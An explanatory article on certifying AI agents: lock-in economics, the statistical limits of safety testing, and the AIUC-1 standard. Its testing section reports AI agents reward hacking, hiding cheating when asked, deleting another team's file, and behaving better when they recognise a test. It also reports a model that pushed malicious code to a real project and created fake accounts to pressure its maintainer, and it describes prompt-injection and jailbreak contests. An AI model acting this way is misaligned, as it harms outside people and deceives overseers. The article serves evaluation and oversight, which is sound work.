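# Lock-in effects of the first certification criteria for AI agents

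## How certification works and why first criteria can be hard to change

Certification is a formal statement by one organisation that a product, service or other organisation meets published requirements. Buyers rely on it when they cannot check for themselves. Electrical goods, organic food and cloud software all have certification schemes. In 2025 and 2026, private companies and standards bodies began building schemes for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools and taking actions, with limited human review. AIUC-1, a private standard, is an early example.

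Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether an agent is safe, but auditors need requirements to apply now, so somebody has to pick a first set before researchers agree. Once auditors have learned that set and buyers ask for it by name, it may be hard to replace, even with a better one. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether markets get locked in this way, and much of their argument also applies to certification.

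### Who does what

A standard writer drafts the criteria, which are the requirements that a product or organisation must meet and which many standards call controls. An auditor examines the firm seeking certification and judges whether it meets the criteria. In some schemes the auditor also issues the certificate, and in others a separate certification body does. An accreditor checks that the auditor or certification body is competent. The certified firm supplies the evidence and usually pays for the certification. The relying buyer sees the certificate, but seldom the evidence, and decides whether to sign a contract. The certification scheme consists of the criteria, the rules for checking them and the body that issues the certificate.

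Traditionally, separate organisations write standards, certify against them and accredit the certifiers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. Certification bodies issue them, and the country's national accreditation body usually accredits those bodies, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation adds an independent check on the certifier, but it is optional. The StandardsPortal *Glossary*, a US reference on standards, ties accreditation to competence in specific tasks, such as testing or inspection. An auditor with a good record in checking paperwork may have no skill in red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail.

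Oversight of private standards can be looser. The certification company DNV notes in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that the scheme's owner often governs accreditation for standards outside the ISO family. One organisation may then write the criteria, choose who audits against them and earn more as more firms enrol. This removes an outside check, though it does not prove that anything is wrong with the criteria.

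TRUSTe, a company later renamed TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that TRUSTe claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies but often didn't. It also cites evidence from Benjamin Edelman that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. A seal that takes little effort to get is most attractive to firms that would have trouble earning trust any other way, an effect economists call adverse selection.

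### What a criterion can ask for

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker. A certification scheme could address it by requiring a document, such as a written policy signed by a manager. It could require a management process, in which someone at the firm reviews attack reports every quarter, assigns the fixes and keeps a record. Or it could require tested behaviour, for example that fewer than ten of a tester's 1,000 attacks succeed.

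An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that the policy exists. Checking the process takes interviews and a sample of records covering several months. The test requires a set of attacks, access to the agent and someone who can judge whether an attack succeeded, and its result applies only to the version tested. People designing a new scheme in a hurry will find it easiest to start with documents. However, a firm with an excellent policy could still have an agent that fails against the first attack, and an agent could withstand attacks even if the firm has no policy.

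Professional scheme designers keep these kinds of assessment separate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to conformity assessment schemes, has separate annexes for schemes that certify products, schemes that certify management systems, and schemes built on inspection or on testing. Buyers are less careful, and can easily mistake a certificate for a firm's management system for a statement about how its agent behaves when the firm puts the logo next to the product.

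Tests also have limits. Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should claim only what anyone can feasibly know given the current state of the science. They doubt that a certifier could put a useful bound on the chance that an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. They also list more modest claims, such as which tools the agent can access and how much autonomy it is allowed.

Any of these criteria can be met through checkbox compliance, which means satisfying a criterion's wording or evidence requirements without achieving its purpose. One example is a quarterly review that lasts four minutes and approves everything. Another is tuning an agent to resist the 1,000 known attacks while leaving it vulnerable to a slightly different one.

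### The economics of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a standard persists because changing it is costly or hard to coordinate, even when a better one is known. The usual example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, who developed a typewriter from 1867 onwards. The machine's typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. By the mid-1890s engineers had largely removed the technical reason for QWERTY, but the industry still settled on it.

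David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Typists' skills had to match the machine, so a typewriter's value to an office depended on which typists the office could hire. Every additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn, and the growing supply of QWERTY typists made the machines a better purchase. The training was also close to irreversible. Fitting a different keyboard was cheap compared with retraining a typist, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

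The argument about typists applies fairly well to auditors. A software firm can rewrite a policy in a week, but a profession moves more slowly once it has trained on one list of controls and has templates and software to match. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, later drew the link to organisations directly, comparing the information channels and codes they need to highly durable capital assets. A numbered list of controls is such a code. A criterion written around one year's agents and tests can also outlive both, as the keyboard layout outlived the typebars that jammed.

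The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the general theory in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, reproduces the payoffs. In the simpler case, half of the people prefer technology A by 2 points, half prefer B by the same amount, and each technology gains 1 point for every ten previous adoptions. Early on, the technologies' shares fluctuate depending on who happens to choose first. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do best by choosing A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Neither technology is better for everyone, so this outcome does not necessarily leave society as a whole worse off.

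In Arthur's other, more troubling case, all adopters have the same payoffs. Technology A's payoff is 10 for the first adopter and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The two would be equal at 13 after thirty adoptions, and after ninety B's payoff would be 31 and A's 19. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, the next has even more reason to do the same, and B never reaches thirty adoptions. In certification, A might be a checklist of documents that works on the first day, and B a testing regime that gives poor results until testers have seen enough agents to learn which tests predict trouble.

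Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2004) uses the term "excess early power" to mean that early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later adopters. For agent certification, the early adopters are the first firms to buy and sell agents. What they happen to want from a certificate, probably speed, will count for more than what later users need.

Excess early power concerns who chooses a standard, while excess inertia means that a group finds it too hard to move from an old standard to a new one when the move would be worth making. Klemperer credits Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 work with showing that both excess inertia and its opposite, excess momentum, are possible in theory. In their model, much depends on what firms know about each other. Firms that all want to move, and know that the others do, will move, but firms that are unsure about the others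 may each wait.

### A worked example of switching

Suppose every buyer of AI agents asks for the same certificate, and each gains 4 from doing so because suppliers already hold it and staff know how to read it. A better standard then appears that is worth 3 more to each buyer, but switching to it costs 2 in new forms and training.

| | Everyone stays | One buyer moves alone | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
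| Using the same certificate as the others | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Better standard | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Switching cost | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total for the buyer who decides | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Change compared with staying | 0 | −3 | +1 |

In the example, a buyer who switches to the new standard alone loses 3, but if all buyers switch together, each gains 1. Every buyer can therefore know that the new standard is better and still do best by keeping the old one as long as the others do.

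Assume that the benefit of 4 is proportional to the share of other buyers with the same certificate, so that a buyer who shares a certificate with half of the others gets 2. If a share *p* of the others has moved, then moving brings 4*p* + 3 − 2 and staying brings 4(1 − *p*). Moving is better once 8*p* exceeds 3, or once more than three-eighths of the others have moved. The rest then follow out of self-interest. A government, or a few very large customers acting together, might account for enough of a market to start the move alone. This is one reason Klemperer thinks that procurement policy and standards organisations matter more than usual in such markets.

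### The case against lock-in

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that stories like these prove far less than people suppose. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Those experiments are dubious, as Puffert agrees, and the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. But Puffert points out that they never dealt with David's account of how typing schools spread QWERTY. They argued that makers of rival keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Their criticism therefore weakens David's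 evidence that QWERTY did harm without refuting his account of how it spread.

The theoretical reply that Liebowitz and Margolis published five years later, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, matters more here. It separates three kinds of persistence that other economists had treated as one. The first is harmless, because the early choice binds later ones but was as good as any other. The second is regrettable but not a mistake, because nobody could have known about the better option at the time and changing now would cost more than it brings. The third is remediable error, where a better arrangement is feasible, someone knows or could have known about it, and the gain exceeds the cost of switching, yet people don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis count only remediable error as a market failure, and they doubt that it lasts, because whoever spots it can make money by fixing it.

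In the worked example, if switching costs 4 instead of 2, every buyer ends up 1 worse off even when all switch together, so keeping the inferior standard is the right decision. At the original cost of 2, switching together gains each buyer 1, but it is worthwhile only if organising the move costs less than that per buyer. The owner of the better standard could try paying buyers to switch. Under the proportional rule, the first buyer needs a payment of 3, and the required payment falls steadily to zero once three-eighths of the market has switched. The payments average 1.5 across those buyers, or about 0.56 per buyer across the whole market. Since the move is worth 1 per buyer, an owner who can later charge for the certificate could recover the money.

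Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Certification standards often have owners. Unfortunately, an owner with worse criteria and more money can use the same tactic, and Klemperer finds that markets with network effects tend to favour a proprietary technology, whose owner can market it strategically, over an open one.

Experimental evidence tends to support the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog's history of the keyboard dispute, reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no groups that stayed with an inferior product in their laboratory experiments. Certificates are a harder case than most products, though, because a buyer may never learn that better criteria would have caught a fault in its agent. Puffert argues more broadly that the cases which interest believers in path dependence typically involve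 poor foresight, so showing that well-informed people escape inferior products does not settle much. Two critics of path dependence, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that less is known outside them. Certification is only partly a private market, since committees write many of the criteria and governments refer to them.

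At least one recent case looks like real lock-in. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which routes they can offer, and any network can claim a route it does not have. In 2008, Chan and colleagues recount, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because the benefits arrive only once enough of them have switched. The theory of excess inertia predicts this kind of slow adoption of a better version. Whether it is a remediable error in the strict sense depends on what switching would cost everyone, which the example does not show.

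### How criteria persist

Old criteria survive mostly for mundane reasons. Audit firms build evidence-collection software, checklists and courses around a particular standard's controls. Adding a control requires more software and training, and removing one wastes some of what they have already paid for.

Procurement departments copy the name of a certificate into their forms. Years later, the person handling the form may not know why it is there, and no supplier will risk a sale by arguing about it. Insurers can also make the criteria harder to change if they tie a premium or a condition of cover to a certificate. They want several years of claims under the same criteria to price the risk, and a revision makes later claims harder to compare with earlier ones.

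Crosswalks are tables that map the criteria of one standard onto those of another. They save work because a firm can use the same evidence for two audits. They also give the writers of a new standard a reason to keep the old categories, since a criterion with no match in the old standard looks like an added expense. An old criterion can therefore remain in a standard that was meant to replace it.

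First criteria are probably hardest to change when a law refers to them. Under some statutes, a firm that follows a named standard is presumed to have met the legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). A firm that departs from that standard, even for a better one, gives up this protection.

People who have made these investments stand to lose something if the criteria are revised. Standards capture occurs when parties whose interests differ from those of the people a standard should protect control its content, and it can happen without bad faith. Consultants, audit firms and companies that already hold the certificate understand the criteria best and can pay someone to attend committee meetings. Buyers are scattered, and people whom an agent might harm may not know the committee exists. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be captured too, and suggest outside oversight and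 rules requiring certifiers to disclose how they work.

### The case for early standards

Having no standard also duplicates work. If fifty buyers each vet the same twenty suppliers, they carry out 1,000 reviews, where a shared scheme would need twenty audits. A small buyer will skip the review and trust the supplier's account of its agent, which it may be unable to check, as Chan and colleagues observe. They expect that some companies will need extra assurance before using agents for valuable work, because it is hard to make agents resistant to attack. They also think certification could lead to a race to the top, since developers have a reason to build in a desirable property if buyers can choose to deal only with agents certified as having it.

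Delaying the first criteria would not keep the question open, because buyers who want agents this year will not wait. Klemperer similarly finds it unclear what could have persuaded the first generations of typists to wait for a better keyboard. Buyers will write their own questionnaires, many of them incompatible, and these can become habits just as easily. Formal consensus can be painfully slow when the parties want different outcomes.

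However, Chan and colleagues caution that a certificate may create false security if nobody can yet give meaningful guarantees about an agent's behaviour, and a buyer who would otherwise have been careful may stop checking. An early standard is easier to defend when its owners collect evidence of what it misses and can act on it. Their ability to act depends on the revision mechanism, meaning the rules for who may change the standard, how often, on what evidence, and when old certificates expire. A crude standard with a good revision mechanism may well do less harm than a better one that nobody can change.

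Theory alone cannot show whether a given set of first criteria was harmless, unlucky or an avoidable mistake. For that one needs the history of actual schemes, and five questions to ask of each:

1. What were the first criteria, and did they concern documents, management processes or tested behaviour?
2. Who wrote them, and what did the writers stand to gain?
3. What evidence tested them, and did it show them to be useful or wrong?
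4. How long did revision take, counting from the time when the evidence was available?
5. What survived the revision, whether in the text of the standard or in the habits of auditors and buyers?

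## What tests can and cannot show about an agent's safety

Much of the evidence on whether a certification criterion works for AI agents has to come from tests. At the end of 2026, testers can often prove that an agent is unsafe, but they have no accepted way to prove that one is safe. A recording of an agent leaking a password or obeying a planted instruction is enough to show that it is unsafe. An agent that does neither may be well behaved, or it may have faced easy scenarios, a weak attacker or a careless grader. Some models also recognise tests and may behave better in them than in real use.

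### How testers examine an agent

A test scenario consists of a task, some tools and an environment, such as a copy of a company's file system. Testers often simulate the environment so that the agent's actions have no real effects. They record each step until the agent finishes or runs out of turns, and a grader then decides whether the run passed. Sometimes the grader is a short program that checks, for example, whether a file still exists. In other cases, a person or another language model has to read the record. The pass rate is the share of runs that passed.

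The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, or "reward hacking", means satisfying the scoring system with a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a grader that measured only free space would have passed the run.

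Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer can learn something from differences that large, but the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is too small to mean much. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair.

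Red-teaming can reveal that a failure is possible, but how many failures it finds depends heavily on the tester's skill and patience.

### What a clean record is worth

An agent that fails in a fraction *p* of runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure. For a failure rate of 3% and 100 runs, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or slightly under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 100 runs can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would complete all 100 runs without failing less than one time in twenty.

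Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the general limit, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
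| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

A rate of 300 failures in 100,000 tasks may be tolerable for an agent that drafts marketing copy, but probably not for one that makes payments. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

Pass marks above zero need similar care. If a scheme requires that fewer than ten of 1,000 attacks succeed, an agent that lets nine through will pass, but its true rate could easily be 1.5% rather than below 1%. Retakes are a bigger problem. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If its maker can take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 75%. A scheme that does not count every attempt will end up certifying some agents only because their makers kept retaking the test.

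The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. Suppose a tester runs 25 scenarios 40 times each and sees no failures. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the agent fails, those 1,000 runs provide little more information than 25 would. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 11%, instead of 0.3%.

### New tools, new versions and new attackers

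Even a correct limit applies only to the kind of situation the tester sampled. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model together with one user's tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of the same model can behave differently enough to justify different treatment. For example, an agent that passed its tests when it could only read email has not been tested on sending it.

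Test results also differ between versions of a model. In November 2026, Gray Swan published reports on two Google models within a week of each other. It found cheating in 18.6% of runs for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. A customer may not know that the version has changed. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a grading system for agents, lists silent changes to the underlying model among the failures that agents introduce.

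Attackers pose a harder problem because they respond to the defence. An agent tuned to known prompt injections, or protected by a filter that catches them, can score very well against them, but an attacker who knows about the defence will rewrite the hidden instruction until something gets through. A useful test would measure how the defence performs against someone who has studied it and can keep trying, which a fixed list of old attacks cannot do.

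Gray Swan runs public contests to collect new prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of the messages (2.8%) got past the safeguards. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. At 0.3% per message, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers may learn from their failures or repeat them, depending on their skill.

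Only 1,179 of the contestants broke any model. An auditor who hired a contestant at random would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of picking someone who found nothing, although some of those who failed may not have tried for long. A certificate based on a red-team exercise that found no failures should include who the attackers were and how long they tried.

### When the score itself is wrong

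A test can also give a wrong result because the agent passed without doing the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 resulting records. To pass this kind of exercise, an agent has to obtain and submit a secret string of text. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own infrastructure, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1%.

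Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of the records from a benchmark called Cybench, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful records. These figures have different denominators and cover different sets of models, so the earlier auditors didn't necessarily miss most of the cheating. But the figures show how little buyers can learn about one group of models from an audit of another.

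The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, which a grader checking only for web searches would miss.

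Asking an agent what it did cannot replace reading the record of its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Training can make a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts, less informative. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in that reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. An auditor who counted those mentions would then wrongly record an improvement. Any certification criterion based on a visible sign of misconduct carries the same risk, because developers will train their models not to show that sign.

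### Agents that recognise a test

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with open internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

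Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. Just before the attack, the researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

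After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. An auditor who interviewed this agent about its rules would have heard the right answers despite its behavior. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but any rate in that range would be alarming after an explicit prohibition.

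The same researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models behaved the same way. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped short.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
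| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles, so it might attack in an environment with fewer of them. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits they have been given, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates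 to better alignment, since the models may have attacked less because they recognised the test.

Recognizing a test can also bias the result in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said a real person was part of a simulation.

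This evidence covers only hacking exercises, and much of it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. But it is enough to undermine the rule of three for any model that recognises tests. Ten thousand clean runs of such a model put an upper bound on how often it fails when it thinks it is being tested. More runs of the same kind would tighten that bound but would not show how often the model fails otherwise.

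### What testers can check well today

Some safety properties depend mainly on the software around the model. Ordinary security methods work well for testing these, and they don't require predicting what the agent will choose to do. To check an access limit, a tester can use the agent's own credentials to attempt each forbidden action and confirm that the system refuses. To check logging, the tester performs a known series of actions and compares it with the log. To check secret handling, the tester plants a fake password in the agent's environment and confirms that it never appears in the agent's messages or log files.

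Checking the test environment can matter as much as any behavioural test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Trying once to load an outside web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the error before any model ran.

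Investigators also need good logs to repeat a search and correct their own mistakes. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. After finding it in August, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Researchers have put less effort into these properties than their usefulness would suggest. When Naik and colleagues searched the descriptions of 103 benchmarks by keyword, they flagged only eight for authorisation and 11 for actions with serious consequences. Their own system rates an agent on 40 capabilities, such as fixed limits on its runs, approval for consequential actions and protection of secrets, and places it on a scale from zero to seven stripes. An agent can earn at most two stripes from its documents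 and code. To earn more, it must behave safely in actual runs.

The researchers tried the system on 30 publicly available agents, using only code and documents. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 received no level because the language-model judges had not been shown the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges were shown a different selection of evidence. This was a first trial, and the researchers changed the rules after seeing early results. Still, similar problems are likely in a scheme that lets the firm choose which files the auditor sees.

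Access limits cap the damage an agent can do, but they do not ensure that it behaves well with the access it has. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file presumably had permission to delete files.

### What a certificate can honestly claim

More than 100 scientists, officials and company representatives from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They judged that AI auditing was still immature and listed several gaps that affect certification. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict how an agent performs in real use. Researchers need tests that remain valid when a model detects that it is being tested, and better methods for testing several agents working together. They also have no established way to estimate worst-case risk with high confidence, because a system might behave worse than anything testers have found. It is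 also unclear how much access to a system an auditor needs for each kind of test.

A standard that requires tests now, as AIUC-1 does, must choose them before these problems are solved. Chan and colleagues propose that a certificate should claim only what can be known, which would let such a standard avoid misleading anyone. A certificate could state that the agent cannot reach the payment system, that its log records every tool call, or that it deletes sensitive information after use. For behaviour, it could state that a named red team attacked version 3.1, with five named tools, 1,000 times in October and succeeded twice. The claim that the agent "resists prompt injection" would go beyond this evidence.

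Chan and colleagues also ask how a buyer can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent actually in use, and when a certifier should revoke one. They point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date the longer it operates. Annual renewal is a poor fit for agents, since the model behind one can change several times a year. A new model or tool should at least trigger a new test.

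## AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents

AIUC-1 combines a yearly audit with new tests of the agent at least every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American startup, launched the standard in July 2025. The company aimed to give buyers of AI agents something like SOC 2, the auditor's report that software firms show customers as evidence of how they protect data. AIUC also sells insurance for agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million and that one of its founders was the first product hire at Anthropic.

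### Who wrote it

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, names three organisations that helped to develop the standard: the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. AIUC has also gathered a consortium of security chiefs from large companies. In their announcements, Schellman reported more than 60 members from Fortune 500 firms, while KPMG reported more than 250 from the Fortune 1000.

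Security chiefs decide whether their employers may buy an agent, so AIUC-1 involved them from the start. That is a sensible way to write a standard buyers will use, but it also means that the people who shaped it mostly worry about leaked data, intrusions and who is to blame afterwards. Of the 51 requirements in the July 2026 release, 33 concern data and privacy, security or accountability, and two concern harm to society. Apart from perhaps MITRE, none of the named contributors represents the people outside these companies whom an agent might harm.

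*AIUC-1* (2026), from the AI wiki ai-era, lists the voice-software company ElevenLabs both as a technical contributor to the standard and as the first voice-AI company certified under it. Firms that build agents know things about them that nobody else does, so a standard written without their help would probably be worse. But a firm that helps write a standard and later seeks certification under it has an obvious interest in what the standard requires.

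### From scoping to certificate

The firm first chooses which agent to submit. According to Schellman, a firm with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, the one that acts most freely, sees the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's own staff then gather the firm's policies, technical documents and test procedures, compare them with the criteria, and help the firm close the gaps. An accredited auditor examines the evidence. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, this includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The whole process takes most firms four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the technical tests are repeated at least once a quarter.

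An auditor can inspect a configuration in eight weeks but cannot watch a quarterly review happen twice. To judge whether a management process works, the auditor therefore has to rely on records the firm kept before it applied for certification.

Sources disagree about who runs the technical tests. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, says the auditors do. AIUC says that it runs the recurring technical tests itself, while accredited auditors assess the controls, and that it issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials. AIUC's account should settle the matter. It appears in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system. BSI, a British certification company, describes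 its own part as an "Operational Controls Audit", which is consistent with this account.

AIUC-1 calls these tests "third-party testing". AIUC is a third party to the firm that built the agent, but hardly one to the certificate, because it wrote the criteria, helped the firm prepare, attacks the agent and decides whether the agent passes.

### What the criteria require

AIUC calls each criterion a requirement and breaks it down into controls, which are specific measures. It sorts the controls into "shoulds" and "mays". The release of 15 July 2026 has six domains:

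| Domain | Requirements | "Should" controls | "May" controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| B. Security | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| C. Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 |
| D. Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| E. Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 118 | 66 |

Cabahu instead counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls under 51 requirements. The two counts may be of different things, since AIUC also keeps a list of evidence items, and one item can cover several controls. For adversarial testing, AIUC cites a single item where the release has four "shoulds".

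Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of how the agent behaves. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's remit, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and tool calls. This is more behavioural testing than a policy checklist would have, and it is the best thing about the standard. Most of the other requirements concern documents, management processes, or safeguards that an auditor can confirm by reading code and settings.

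However, the published criteria set no pass mark for any of the six. A firm must have the tests done, record the results and track its fixes, but AIUC has to judge how many successful attacks are too many when it reviews the results. A buyer who knows only that an agent is certified therefore can't tell whether it resisted every attack or let through a number that AIUC found tolerable.

Under requirement C001, the firm writes its own list of risk categories and grades their severity. Several later requirements, including four of the six outside tests, refer to this list. This lets a hospital's agent and a shoe shop's agent face different tests, as they should, but it also gives a firm some room to leave out a risk it would rather not have tested.

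### Three criteria and the idea of safety in each

Requirement A003 limits the data an agent can reach, based on its task, its role and the user it is serving. The only step it lists as a "should" is configuring those limits. The firm might show the auditor that a support agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to. This treats an agent as safe if it cannot reach data it doesn't need, however it behaves, which is a modest definition that can be checked. The separate test of tool calls, D004, includes attempts to reach restricted data.

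The stronger measures in A003 are all optional, worded as things a company "may" do. They include giving each agent its own verifiable identity, granting permissions for a single subtask only, and stopping an agent from silently inheriting the powers of the agent that started it. Yet AIUC put a unique and attributable identity for every agent first when it advised the Financial Stability Board on what banks should want from agents. AIUC evidently knows that when several agents share one account, an auditor may have trouble working out which of them sent a payment.

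Two requirements cover harmful output. Under C003, the firm must use safeguards such as content filters and limits on advice in sensitive fields. Under C010, outside experts must test the agent at least every three months, using benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a public collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Both list the same harms: distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception.

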